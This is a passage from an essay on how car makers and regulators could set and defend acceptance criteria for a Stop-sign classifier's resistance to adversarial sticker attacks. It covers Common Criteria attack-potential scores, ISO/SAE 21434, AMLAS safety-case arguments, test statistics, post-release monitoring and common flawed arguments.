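The VAN level therefore covers two of the six parts of an acceptance criterion, the attacker and the test effort. It also implies a value, since no attack within the limit may succeed. It doesn't cover the permitted changes, because Common Criteria places no constraints on the attack method. The security requirement for the car would have to state them, for instance by requiring the car to recognise a Stop sign with one sticker covering up to 2.4% of the image. Without a limit on the changes, painting over the whole sign would count as a successful attack worth 0 points.

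Someone also has to choose the level. Common Criteria suggests scoring every attack that must not succeed and claiming a level that covers the highest score. But the author of the requirements, who may be the developer, does the underlying risk assessment. A regulator could choose the level for all car makers, and could explain a level such as "an expert with two weeks and a test bench" to the public more easily than a success rate of 0.1%.

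### What the automotive assurance levels specify

Car makers already rate attacks by the attacker's effort. ISO/SAE 21434 is the main standard for automotive cybersecurity, and a UN regulation requires a risk assessment of the vehicle for type approval (Breier and Hou, 2026, *Automotive Hardware Attacks*). The standard doesn't prescribe how to rate the feasibility of an attack, but an annex gives three example methods. One uses the five factors and the same boundaries at 14, 20 and 25 points, so an attack that scores 13 points or less is rated as having "high" feasibility.

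Another method rates feasibility only by the route of the attack, and gives any attack that needs physical access a rating of "very low". A sticker doesn't fit this scheme well, because the attacker touches the sign but not the car. If an analyst classed it as physical, the published sticker that scored 0 points would drop from "high" feasibility to "very low", however easily it fooled the classifier.

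The standard also introduces cybersecurity assurance levels, CAL1 to CAL4, which scale the rigour of the engineering work rather than the product's resistance to attack. For example, *Cybersecurity Assurance Levels Supporting ISO/SAE 21434 Objectives* (Wooderson, 2025) proposes rules for who may assess a product, based on a later draft with three levels. Under this proposal, CAL1 needs no cybersecurity assessment, CAL2 needs an assessor from outside the team, and CAL3 needs one who is independent of the whole department. A manufacturer could do all this work at the highest level, find that stickers fool the classifier 30% of the time, and record its reasons for accepting the risk.

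A newer concept, targeted attack feasibility, specifies how strong the protection should be. It is the attack feasibility rating that should remain once the protective measures are in place. A target of "low" would mean that every remaining attack needs at least 20 points, the same limit as VAN.4. This is the closest the automotive documents come to an acceptance criterion for attacks, but it has little force so far. The concept belongs to ISO/SAE DPAS 8475, which DIN's *Road vehicles* (2026) lists as a draft of July 2026. GlobalPlatform's *Overview of ISO PAS 8475* (2025) reports that in an earlier version the concept appeared only in an informative annex.

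### Scores can fall after certification

Suppose a classifier passes at VAN.3 because the lowest-scoring attack the evaluator found scores 17 points. Somebody then publishes a program that lets a layman do the expert's part of the work. The attack loses its 6 points for expertise and now scores 11, which would have failed the classifier. Common Criteria acknowledges that freely distributed tools reduce the expertise an attacker needs, but an evaluator can't account for a tool that doesn't exist yet.

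Breier and Hou calculated that publication changed the scores of attacks on car electronics by up to 16 points, while the Moderate band is 6 points wide. Attackers can also save effort by finding a method that needs less information. In *Model-Free Stealthy Attack on Vehicle Systems and Its Implications for ISO/SAE 21434* (2026), removing the need to know the target system lowered the required attack potential by 13 points and raised the feasibility by two bands.

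For smartcards, evaluators score the work of finding an attack separately from the work of repeating it on another card. The distinction matters even more for stickers, which may score 17 points for development and 0 for copying. But a regulator couldn't apply the limit to the copying score, because almost any sticker is easy to copy once it exists. It would be more practical to rescore the classifier whenever somebody publishes a relevant attack, and to give the manufacturer a deadline for an update if the new score is too low.

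Buyers may also know little about attacks just beyond the certified level. The Swedish certification body FMV explains that a VAN.2 evaluation doesn't consider attacks that need Moderate potential or more. A road authority that bought tunnel cameras with a VAN.2 certificate would not learn from the certificate whether a 17-point attack works against them.

### When some attacks always succeed

Common Criteria can handle a mechanism that an attacker defeats by luck. It converts the chance of success per attempt into time. In its example, a terminal accepts a four-digit code with 5,026 possible values and allows about one guess a minute. An attacker needs 2,513 guesses on average, or about 42 hours, so the attack scores only 1 point.

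The same conversion works for stickers, within limits. If each new design has a 1% chance of fooling the car and a test on the street takes ten minutes, an attacker needs about 100 tries, or 17 hours, which scores 0 for time. At 0.01%, the attacker needs about 10,000 tries, or 69 days of continuous work, which scores 10. But an attacker with a copy of the classifier and a computer that tests 100 designs a second can make 10,000 tries in less than two minutes, which scores 0.

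A harder problem is that a classifier may be secure at most signs and vulnerable at a few. The defence that Saxena and colleagues tested misread 14.3% of images under one fairly weak attack, so an expert with two weeks would almost certainly find a sign where a sticker works. On a strict reading of VAN.3, the classifier fails because of that one sign. Every current classifier would probably fail, and the criterion could not distinguish one that is vulnerable at 1% of signs from one that is vulnerable at 60%. Common Criteria lets evaluators adjust a rating when an attack relies on an unlikely chance event, such as a particular angle of the sun, but doesn't specify how unlikely the event must be.

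A workable criterion would therefore need a permitted success rate. It might require that attackers limited to 13 points succeed on no more than 1% of randomly chosen Stop signs, with 95% confidence. This would be suitable against an attacker who wants to cause a crash at one particular junction, but not against one who can choose a junction from the vulnerable 1%.

Evaluators also need to compare the effort of a sticker attack with that of other attacks. *Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications* (2020) points out that a reasonable attacker will probably choose an easier method that doesn't target the AI at all. Putting a bin bag over a Stop sign scores 0 points. If the car has no other way to detect the junction, requiring 14 points for a sticker attack may not protect it much. This comparison somewhat understates the value of the stricter requirement, because a covered sign is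 obvious to other drivers, who may report it, while a small sticker could stay up for months.

### Attempts to rate attacks on machine learning

Researchers have tried several ways of applying such ratings to machine learning. *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems* (2021) asked security experts to rank attack attributes and derived a severity score from the rankings. Kühr, Hamad and colleagues (2024) came closer to the road-sign case in *SoK: Security of the Image Processing Pipeline in Autonomous Vehicles*. They reviewed 42 security papers on vehicle cameras, including work on stickers, and classified the risk of the attacks under ISO/SAE 21434. They wanted consistent criteria because many of the attacks rest on different threat models and assumptions, which makes their risks hard to compare. Neither method sets a pass mark, though both help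 an organisation decide which attacks deserve attention.

*RMF* (2024), by Schröder and Breier, measures the attacker's computing resources, knowledge and time separately. According to Breier and Hou, it concludes that no single value can express the effort of attacking a machine-learning model. If that is right, it counts against the Common Criteria total, which treats 7 points of inside knowledge as equal to two months of work. An attacker with a copy of the network may need only minutes for a search that would otherwise be impractical, so the factors aren't simply additive. Common Criteria describes its values as "not mathematically proven" and allows for adjustments by type of technology. Smartcard evaluators have such an adjustment in ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2025), which draws on years of evaluations. AI evaluators would need similar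 experience before two laboratories could be expected to agree on a score.

The proposal closest to an acceptance criterion is in *AI Cybersecurity in the Automotive Ecosystem* by Wallace Ruiz (2026), who works for the testing company DEKRA. He suggests certifying AI components under SESIP, a security evaluation scheme for connected devices. His draft requirement limits the prediction error that an adversarial pattern may cause within a perturbation boundary, and it becomes stricter at higher levels. Level 2 covers random changes or public tools, Level 3 covers state-of-the-art attacks for the particular field, and Levels 4 and 5 call for formal or semi-formal arguments. The draft doesn't specify values for the perturbation boundary or the error boundary, and Ruiz notes that a catalogue of AI attack methods is also still missing.

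### The two routes compared

| | Integrity-level route | Attacker-based route |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Tolerable rate of harm, rate of attacks, chance that a successful attack causes harm | Class of attacker to withstand; points for time, expertise, knowledge, access and equipment |
| Output | Maximum attack success rate | Minimum effort for any successful attack |
| Still to be set | Perturbation budget, attacker and test effort | Perturbation budget and, for a classifier, a permitted success rate |
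| Main weak points | Nobody knows the rate of attacks; an average hides the attacker's choice of target | Points are matters of judgement; a published tool can lower the score overnight |

Levels defined by the attacker's resources are easier to test in a dispute. If a manufacturer claims that an expert with a test bench can't fool its classifier within two weeks, an assessor can hire such an expert for two weeks and find out. But no laboratory test can check a claim that a car will meet one stickered sign in 10,000 hours of driving.

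## Building an assurance argument on a self-chosen threshold

A car maker that sets its own 1% limit on successful sticker attacks must show both that its road-sign classifier meets the limit and that the limit is strict enough. Attack tests can support only the first claim, and a lenient enough limit would let almost any classifier pass.

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021), from the University of York, separates these claims in its argument pattern. One claim is that the model satisfies its safety requirements, and another is that those requirements properly express what the whole system needs. To support the second claim, the developer asks experts to review the requirements, or simulates a system that meets them and observes the outcome. For instance, the car maker could simulate a car that misreads 1% of stickered Stop signs and count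 the collisions.

AMLAS deals with the machine-learning component, so it takes the tolerable level of harm as given. Its pattern includes an explicit assumption that the engineers responsible for the whole system identified the right requirements. The evidence for that assumption belongs in the car's safety case (an assurance case about safety).

*Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) shows how a developer might derive and defend limits for a Stop-sign detector. The developer first decides how many missed signs per 1,000 miles would be acceptable, perhaps by comparison with a careful and competent driver. Dividing that figure by the number of Stop signs on those miles gives the permitted chance of missing any one sign. Because the camera photographs each sign many times, the developer then works out how many frames the detector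 must get right, and how far away it must see the sign for the car to stop comfortably. In the example, the detector must find the sign in 95% of frames within 80 metres and report a non-existent one in fewer than 1% of frames.

These figures are illustrative, and a reader can't recalculate the 95% because the example doesn't give the acceptable number of misses per 1,000 miles. The example does show how much a component's limit depends on the rest of the car. At 30 frames a second, false detections in 1% of frames would mean about one every three seconds. That would be intolerable if the car braked each time, but may be harmless if the car ignores isolated detections.

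The example's robustness requirement covers rain, fog, glare, poor light, damaged signs and signs that are up to 50% obscured, but it doesn't cover attackers. An attacker chooses a sticker's pattern to cause an error, so a detector that copes with leaves over half the sign could still fail against a sticker covering only 2.4% of the image.

### The argument for the road-sign classifier

The top claim has to be about harm, because that is what the public cares about. Here the claim could be that stickers on Stop signs cause at most one harmful event in ten million hours of driving.

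The claim also needs a context that defines where it applies. Suppose it covers one car model with one version of the software, driving in daylight on public roads in one country, under a driver's supervision. The attacker has a copy of the classifier and may add one sticker covering up to 2.4% of the image area.

The maker then needs a strategy, which explains how narrower claims together support the top claim. A sticker causes harm only if somebody puts it up, it fools the classifier, and neither the car nor the driver prevents the consequences. The strategy is to limit the risk at each step and show that the maker will notice if a limit stops holding.

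| Sub-claim | Evidence | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks succeed on fewer than 1% of Stop signs | 299 attack campaigns on randomly chosen signs, none successful | The test signs resemble those on the road, and the car runs the tested version |
| The test attack was strong enough | Report from an outside team that knew the defence; its results on classifiers with known weaknesses | Real attackers have nothing much stronger |
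| The test covers realistic attackers | Survey of altered signs; trials with larger stickers and projected light | Future attackers will resemble those in the survey |
| The car and driver prevent nine out of ten harmful outcomes | Simulator study with drivers; tests of the map data | Drivers are as attentive on the road as in the simulator |
| A 1% success rate is low enough | Hazard calculation; comparison with stricter limits; record of consultation | Cars meet at most one stickered sign in 10,000 driving hours |
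| The maker will notice and respond if any of this changes | Monitoring plan; a timed rehearsal of a software update | Cars report enough data to reveal an attack |

The evidence on test results and attack strength shows whether the classifier meets the limit, but whether meeting it is enough depends on the other four sub-claims.

### What 299 unsuccessful attacks establish

If 299 independent campaigns all fail, the maker can say with 95% confidence that this attack works on fewer than 1% of the Stop signs in the population it sampled. The test doesn't support the same claim about other attacks or other populations of signs.

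A classifier has to be much better than the limit to pass reliably. One with a true attack success rate of 0.5% would get through 299 campaigns without a successful attack only 22% of the time, and one with a rate of 0.1% would do so 74% of the time. A maker whose classifier fails may therefore be tempted to retest it with fresh signs. But a classifier whose true rate is exactly 1% passes about one test in 20, and ten tries give it a 40% chance of passing at least once, so the assurance case should list every run, including the failures.

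The result is also an average over all the signs in the sample. If 3% of them stand in deep shade, about nine campaigns took place there, and nine failed campaigns are compatible with an attacker success rate of up to 28% in deep shade. A maker that wants to claim 1% for shaded signs needs 299 campaigns on shaded signs. Making such claims for more conditions quickly increases the number of campaigns, because the weather, light and damage levels that Paterson and colleagues list give 1,728 combinations, counting impossible ones.

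The network in the car may also differ from the one in the laboratory. In the same example, the car's hardware needs a lightweight software library that stores the network's weights less precisely, and the developer repeats the verification on that hardware. Repeating it matters for attacks because rounding the weights can stop an old sticker from working or allow a new one to work.

### Attack strength and realistic attackers

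The 95% confidence doesn't cover the quality of the attack, but a simple calculation shows how much the quality matters. Let v be the share of signs for which a working sticker exists, and let d be the share of those signs at which the test attack finds one. The test then succeeds on a share v × d of all signs, so 299 campaigns without a success establish that

v < 1% / d

Up to 2% of signs could be vulnerable if the attack finds half of the working stickers, and up to 10% if it finds a tenth of them.

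Nobody knows d for the classifier under test. The maker can estimate it roughly by having the same team attack several classifiers whose vulnerable signs the maker already knows. If the team finds 80% of them, the maker would need 373 campaigns without a success instead of 299. This estimate is probably optimistic, because known weaknesses tend to be the easier ones to find.

AMLAS requires the people who verify a model to be sufficiently independent of its developers, and requires the verification data to be kept from the developers so that they can't tailor the model to it. Attack tests need the same separation, so the developers shouldn't learn anything about the test signs, but the attackers should have full knowledge of the defence.

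The claim about realistic attackers is harder to support with a test, because it concerns people. A maker might argue that few attackers will obtain its network. Wang and colleagues' low success rate on commercial cars, with stickers prepared on other models, would support this. However, an attacker can buy the camera unit or wait for a leak, so it is safer to test with full knowledge of the network and not claim that it will stay secret. The sticker's size also needs evidence. With the figures behind the 1% limit, larger stickers that always work would have to make up less than 1% of attempts. A maker should look at how people deface signs before claiming that.

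Sticker attacks belong in the same hazard analysis as fog and broken cameras. CEN's May 2026 draft on AI risk management, prEN 18228, notes that cyber threats can themselves be hazards. AMLAS allows a security requirement to count as a safety requirement if it affects how dangerous the model's output can be.

### Protection by the rest of the car

The 1% limit assumes that one successful attack in ten causes harm. Suppose the maker tests this with 50 drivers in a simulator, and five fail to brake when the car ignores a Stop sign. The observed rate is 10%, as assumed, but because the sample is small, the true rate could be as high as 20% at 95% confidence. If the maker uses 20% to be cautious, the permitted attack success rate drops to 0.5%, and the maker needs 598 campaigns without a success. An attack test just large enough to support the 1% limit would then be too small, even if no attack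 succeeded.

Drivers may also do worse on the road than in a simulator, where they know somebody is watching. The AMLAS guidance tells developers to consider automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much, when they rely on a human as a fallback. A driver whose car has stopped correctly at the last 500 junctions is likely to be slower to brake at the next one.

UL 4600, an American standard for evaluating the safety of autonomous products, offers little help with this part of the argument. According to UL Standards & Engagement's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products UL 4600*, its scope assumes that the vehicle drives without human supervision and excludes human drivers' vigilance and ability to take over. The maker of a driver-assistance system can use other parts of the standard but needs another source of evidence about drivers.

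Map data could reduce the reliance on drivers. Under AMLAS, a safeguard that doesn't use machine learning can reduce the demands on the component that does. The maker then has to show that the map includes the Stop signs in question and that the car gives the map priority over the camera when the two conflict.

### Monitoring after release

Several of the assumptions can become false after the car goes on sale. Paterson and colleagues distinguish online monitoring, which checks the component against its requirements while it operates, from offline monitoring, which looks for changes that make the requirements themselves unsuitable. A sticker attack requires both. While driving, the car can compare the sign it reads with the map and rely on the map if they differ. At head office, engineers can watch for newly published attacks and count altered signs in images from the fleet.

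The engineers can check the assumed attack rate against the images. At one stickered Stop sign per 10,000 hours of driving, a million cars driven for an hour a day would meet about 100 such signs a day, and a classifier at the 1% limit would misread about one of them. If the images showed 1,000 encounters a day, the attack rate would be ten times the assumed one, and the permitted attack success rate would fall to 0.1%. The monitoring plan should specify in advance what the maker will do in that case and how quickly.

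Monitoring can also reveal hazards that the original analysis missed. Paterson and colleagues describe an AI system for diagnosing prostate cancer, already in clinical use, that could correctly report a cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue. The developers had not identified this hazard during design, and its discovery led them to reassess the hazard analysis.

Standards for self-driving cars increasingly cover monitoring after deployment. According to UL, the third edition of UL 4600 (March 2023) defines one form of safety performance indicator more precisely. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (Mudunuri, 2026) describes this monitoring, including cybersecurity, as part of the safety case under ISO 5083. An indicator for the road-sign classifier could be the number of disagreements with the map per million signs, though it would miss any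 attack on a sign that isn't on the map.

### Grounds for choosing 1%

AMLAS names three sources of risk acceptance criteria: an existing system, existing standards and the views of stakeholders. No standard supplies a threshold for sticker attacks, but the maker can still compare its car with an accepted system or a human driver, or seek the agreement of the people affected. Safety engineering also allows a threshold based on a hazard budget or on the best robustness that is reasonably achievable.

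The hazard budget doesn't justify the 1% limit if the assumed attack rate is wrong, and nobody can check that rate in advance. A maker that relies on this budget should show how the limit changes across a range of attack rates and explain why it chose the rate it used, instead of presenting 1% as a result of the arithmetic.

A budget also gives the maker no reason to improve once it has met the limit. In a fleet of a million cars, the assumptions behind the 1% would allow about 37 harmful events a year. If better training could cheaply halve the success rate, preventing about 18 of those events, the principle that risk should be as low as reasonably practicable would require the maker to use it. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) builds on an assurance case with separate lines of argument for a quantitative target and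 for this principle, and the road-sign case needs both.

On its own, the principle can justify almost any limit if the available defences are poor. Suppose the best practicable defence still lets attackers succeed at 30% of signs. The maker has done all that anyone could reasonably ask, but the car may still be too dangerous to sell with that function. The principle can therefore support a stricter limit than the hazard budget gives, but it shouldn't be used to support a looser one.

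Parity with human drivers is the most intuitive basis for a threshold, and it works well for fog. Paterson and colleagues want to show that their detector is no worse at spotting Stop signs in fog than a highly competent driver, and both can take the same test. For stickers, parity would require an attack success rate close to zero, so a maker might prefer to compare total accidents. But a better overall record would be very little evidence about the risk to a family living beside a stickered junction.

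Parity with an older car is an even weaker justification for a threshold. Buyers and regulators may have accepted the older car without anyone measuring how it responds to attacks. If attacks on it turned out to succeed 20% of the time, its long presence on the road would show that few people had tried them or that nobody had traced the accidents to stickers, not that anyone had accepted that rate.

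Humans are also difficult to use as a yardstick. The AMLAS guidance points out that society has often left an accountable person, such as a qualified driver or a doctor, to interpret vague safety criteria. No law sets a permitted rate of missed Stop signs for drivers. A developer therefore has to turn "careful and competent" into a number before the car is built, with no official figure to copy.

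The remaining ground for the threshold is agreement with the people affected. The stakeholders that AMLAS mentions include domain experts and users, who may understand vehicle dynamics, the law or earlier failures. Pedestrians are neither, though a car that misses a Stop sign may hit them. The draft prEN 18228 defines "proxies", who could speak for pedestrians, as representatives of groups likely to be affected, including advocacy groups and independent experts.

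Consultation depends on asking people a question they can answer. Few people can say whether a 1% attack success rate is acceptable, but many would have a view on 37 harmful events a year in a fleet of a million cars, especially if they also heard what it would cost to halve that number. Their agreement can legitimise a choice about how much harm to tolerate, but not if the maker picked participants who were likely to agree. It also can't correct the estimate itself, so it no longer supports the threshold if the 37 rests on an attack rate that later proves far too low.

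The maker of the road-sign classifier can probably best defend its threshold by consulting on the tolerable rate of harm and using a hazard budget to convert that into a maximum error rate. It should then go below that maximum wherever it can do so at reasonable cost. Comparing the result with human drivers is a useful check. If people almost never make the same error, the maker should have a good explanation for allowing 1%.

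### Recording the reasons for doubt

Each part of the argument can be wrong, so a reviewer needs to know which doubts the maker considered. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) defines a defeater as any factor, condition or event that weakens or invalidates a safety claim. Its example is the claim that a small drone can fly safely in the current wind, with the defeater "unless unexpected wind shear or turbulence occurs at higher altitudes".

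They used 46 papers to derive 16 criteria for documenting a defeater, and designed a card that covers what, when, who, why, where and how. A card for the road-sign classifier might look like this.

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| What | A new attack may find stickers that the tests missed |
| When | Three months after release, when a university published the attack; software version 4.2 |
| Who | Two engineers from the maker's security team, both with experience of adaptive attacks |
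| Why | The new attack broke a similar defence that had withstood the old one; if it works here, the 1% claim is false |
| Where | Stop signs in daylight; affects the classifier but not the map |
| How | Repeat the 299 campaigns with the new attack; give the map priority until the results arrive; residual risk on unmapped roads; look again if anyone publishes an improved version |

Gohar and colleagues also recommend keeping rejected defeaters and the reasons for rejecting them. This is useful with attacks because a reason such as "nobody outside the company has the network" can suddenly stop being true. They tried the cards on only two case studies and left user studies for later, so it is still unclear whether the cards help reviewers find more mistakes.

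*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) treats a safety case as incomplete until its authors have dismissed every potential defeater or accepted it as a residual doubt. The car maker should check whether people commonly use stickers larger than 2.4% of the image before it runs 299 campaigns, because a larger budget would make those campaigns worthless. A maker could abuse the rule by accepting every inconvenient doubt as residual, so somebody outside the development team should have to agree.

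A starting list of defeaters would help smaller companies. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) offers one, drawn from publicly available safety cases. A maker can use it to check for familiar gaps, but it can't cover attacks that nobody has thought of yet.

Confidence in a claim is usually a matter of degree. *Certus* (2025), a language for calculating confidence in assurance cases, allows degrees of confidence in defeaters too, so a reviewer can record that a doubt is probably justified. In the road-sign case, if a reviewer thought each of the six sub-claims 95% likely to be true, the chance that all six were true could be as low as 70%. A maker therefore can't use the 95% from its attack test as its confidence in the top claim.

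### Four faulty arguments

Many companies draw their assurance cases in Goal Structuring Notation, a set of symbols for claims, strategies and evidence. According to *LLMs as Judges* (2025), the notation's standard also includes guidance for reviewers on judging whether the premises support the conclusion, for example by checking their coverage, relevance and directness. In each of the following arguments, the conclusion doesn't follow even if every premise is true.

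#### A limit set after the results

Suppose a maker runs 400 attack campaigns against a classifier, sees 12 succeed, and then writes a limit of 5% into the safety case. The classifier passes because the measured rate is 3% and the upper end of its 95% confidence interval is just below 5%. If 30 campaigns had succeeded, the maker would have written 10% and the classifier would still have passed. Because the maker chose the limit after seeing the results, the classifier could not have failed, so the pass is no evidence that it is safe.

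Setting a threshold late is sometimes acceptable. The draft ISO/IEC 24029-3 lets an organisation wait for a baseline evaluation, and a maker may learn something relevant during development, such as that drivers correct fewer errors than expected. But the reason for the new value must be one that would have applied regardless of the attack test results. A reviewer should ask what result would have made the maker reject the classifier, and where the maker recorded that before the first attack.

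#### A budget copied from a benchmark

Here the maker reports 99% robust accuracy when every pixel may change by up to 8/255, and concludes that the classifier withstands realistic attacks. That conclusion doesn't follow, even if the figure is correct and the comparison with published defences is fair, because an attacker can use a sticker that changes the pixels it covers by more than 8/255.

The AMLAS guidance makes the same objection to mathematical proofs. A proof that a network is stable when pixel values change by less than 0.06 gives a user little information about how it will perform in rain. A perturbation budget is meaningful only once the developer translates it into real conditions. In an illustrative plot from Paterson and colleagues, the detector meets its requirement up to a fog level of 0.5. The developer can use this result only after showing that fog in normal driving doesn't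 exceed that level.

The reviewer asks the car maker what a person could do to a real sign within this budget, and which easy attacks fall outside it. If those attacks include ordinary stickers, the 99% figure is irrelevant to the top claim.

#### A pass against weak attacks

Suppose the maker applies 299 published sticker designs to 299 signs, finds that the classifier misreads none of them, and concludes that attacks succeed less than 1% of the time. As with known prompt injections, the result applies only to designs from the same collection, not to stickers an attacker computes for this particular classifier.

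Ordinary verification can hide the mistake. Paterson and colleagues recommend that testers gather challenging data with "an adversarial mindset", for example images that combine fog, low light and a partly hidden sign. These images test difficult conditions well, but nobody has optimised them to cause an error. A safety case may therefore truthfully describe its test data as adversarial in this sense even if it includes no attacks.

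It is useful to ask who tried to break the defence with full knowledge of how it works, and what shows that they would have found a weakness. An incompetent team can also report zero successes, so the team's results on classifiers with known weaknesses would be reasonable evidence.

#### Compliance offered as proof of adequacy

A maker may also defend the 1% limit by arguing that its safety case follows a recognised standard, but following UL 4600, a standard specifically about safety cases, would not show that the limit is adequate. Underwriters Laboratories (2020) stated when it published the first edition that the standard defines neither pass/fail criteria for safety nor acceptable risk levels. It said that assessments under the standard emphasise whether the safety case is reasonably complete and well formed. A safety case could be both with a limit of 1% or 10%.

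The standard's scope describes its requirements as "necessary, but possibly not sufficient" for an acceptable safety case. It covers physical attacks, such as damage to a sensor, but leaves out most details of information security beyond a required security plan and some prompts specific to autonomous vehicles. The prompts are not exhaustive, and design teams have to add whatever else is relevant to their vehicle. An assessor could reasonably expect a team to add attacks that use stickers on signs, but the standard does not specify how often such attacks may succeed.

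Compliance is still some evidence that a product is safe. For example, UL 4600 requires a hazard log, and a maker that keeps one is less likely to overlook a hazard. If a standard did set a value for the product, compliance would also be a good argument for that value. A reviewer can find out whether it does by asking which clause supplies the 1% and, if none does, who decided that 1% was enough and why.

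### When the classifier misses the limit

If the outside team succeeds at five of the 299 signs, the observed rate is 1.7%, and the maker can say with 95% confidence only that the true rate is below about 3.5%. The maker can publish that claim, which is true and may help a buyer compare products, but it can't keep the original top claim because, under the same assumptions, a rate of 3.5% allows three and a half times the tolerable harm.

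Added safeguards can close the gap if the maker can show that they work. If 3.5% of attacks succeed, at most one successful attack in 35 may cause harm, instead of one in ten. Map data might achieve this, but the maker needs new evidence, including tests at the five signs where the attack worked. The maker could then claim that the car as a whole stays within the tolerable rate of harm, although the classifier misses its limit. That claim is legitimate only if the original figure of one in ten didn't already include the added safeguards.

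Alternatively, the system can detect a disturbance and pass control to an operator. The December 2025 draft from ISO accepts that organisational measures like this can provide robustness. The assessment then concerns how reliably the system detects disturbances. As with any monitor, the outside team has to attack the detector and the classifier together. The driver also needs enough time to respond, and at a junction there may be only a few seconds.

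The maker can restrict where or when the function works. In an AMLAS example, a pedestrian detector is approved only for daylight, and the car returns control to the driver when a sensor shows that the light is too low. This works because the car can measure the light. A car can also enforce a restriction to roads with verified map data, but not one to "roads without attackers". A restricted claim fits Mudunuri's description of the safety case under ISO 5083 as proof of acceptable safety for specific features and environments.

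A restriction chosen after the test needs a new test. Suppose all five successes happened late in the afternoon, and the other 240 campaigns, in full daylight, produced none. The maker still can't drop the late-afternoon signs and declare a pass for full daylight. The 240 campaigns only show a rate below about 1.2%, and the maker chose the restriction because it removed the failures. It should run 299 new campaigns in full daylight before claiming a rate below 1%.

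The same applies if the maker retrains the classifier. The maker can use the five signs for training, but they then no longer provide evidence that the new version resists other attacks. The outside team needs new signs and time to study the new defence.

The maker could also reduce what the classifier is allowed to do. If the car displays the sign but doesn't brake or accelerate in response, a misreading is less likely to cause an accident, though a driver who relies on the display may still miss a Stop sign. If this still leaves too much risk, the maker should leave the function out of the car, or switch it off in cars already on the road.
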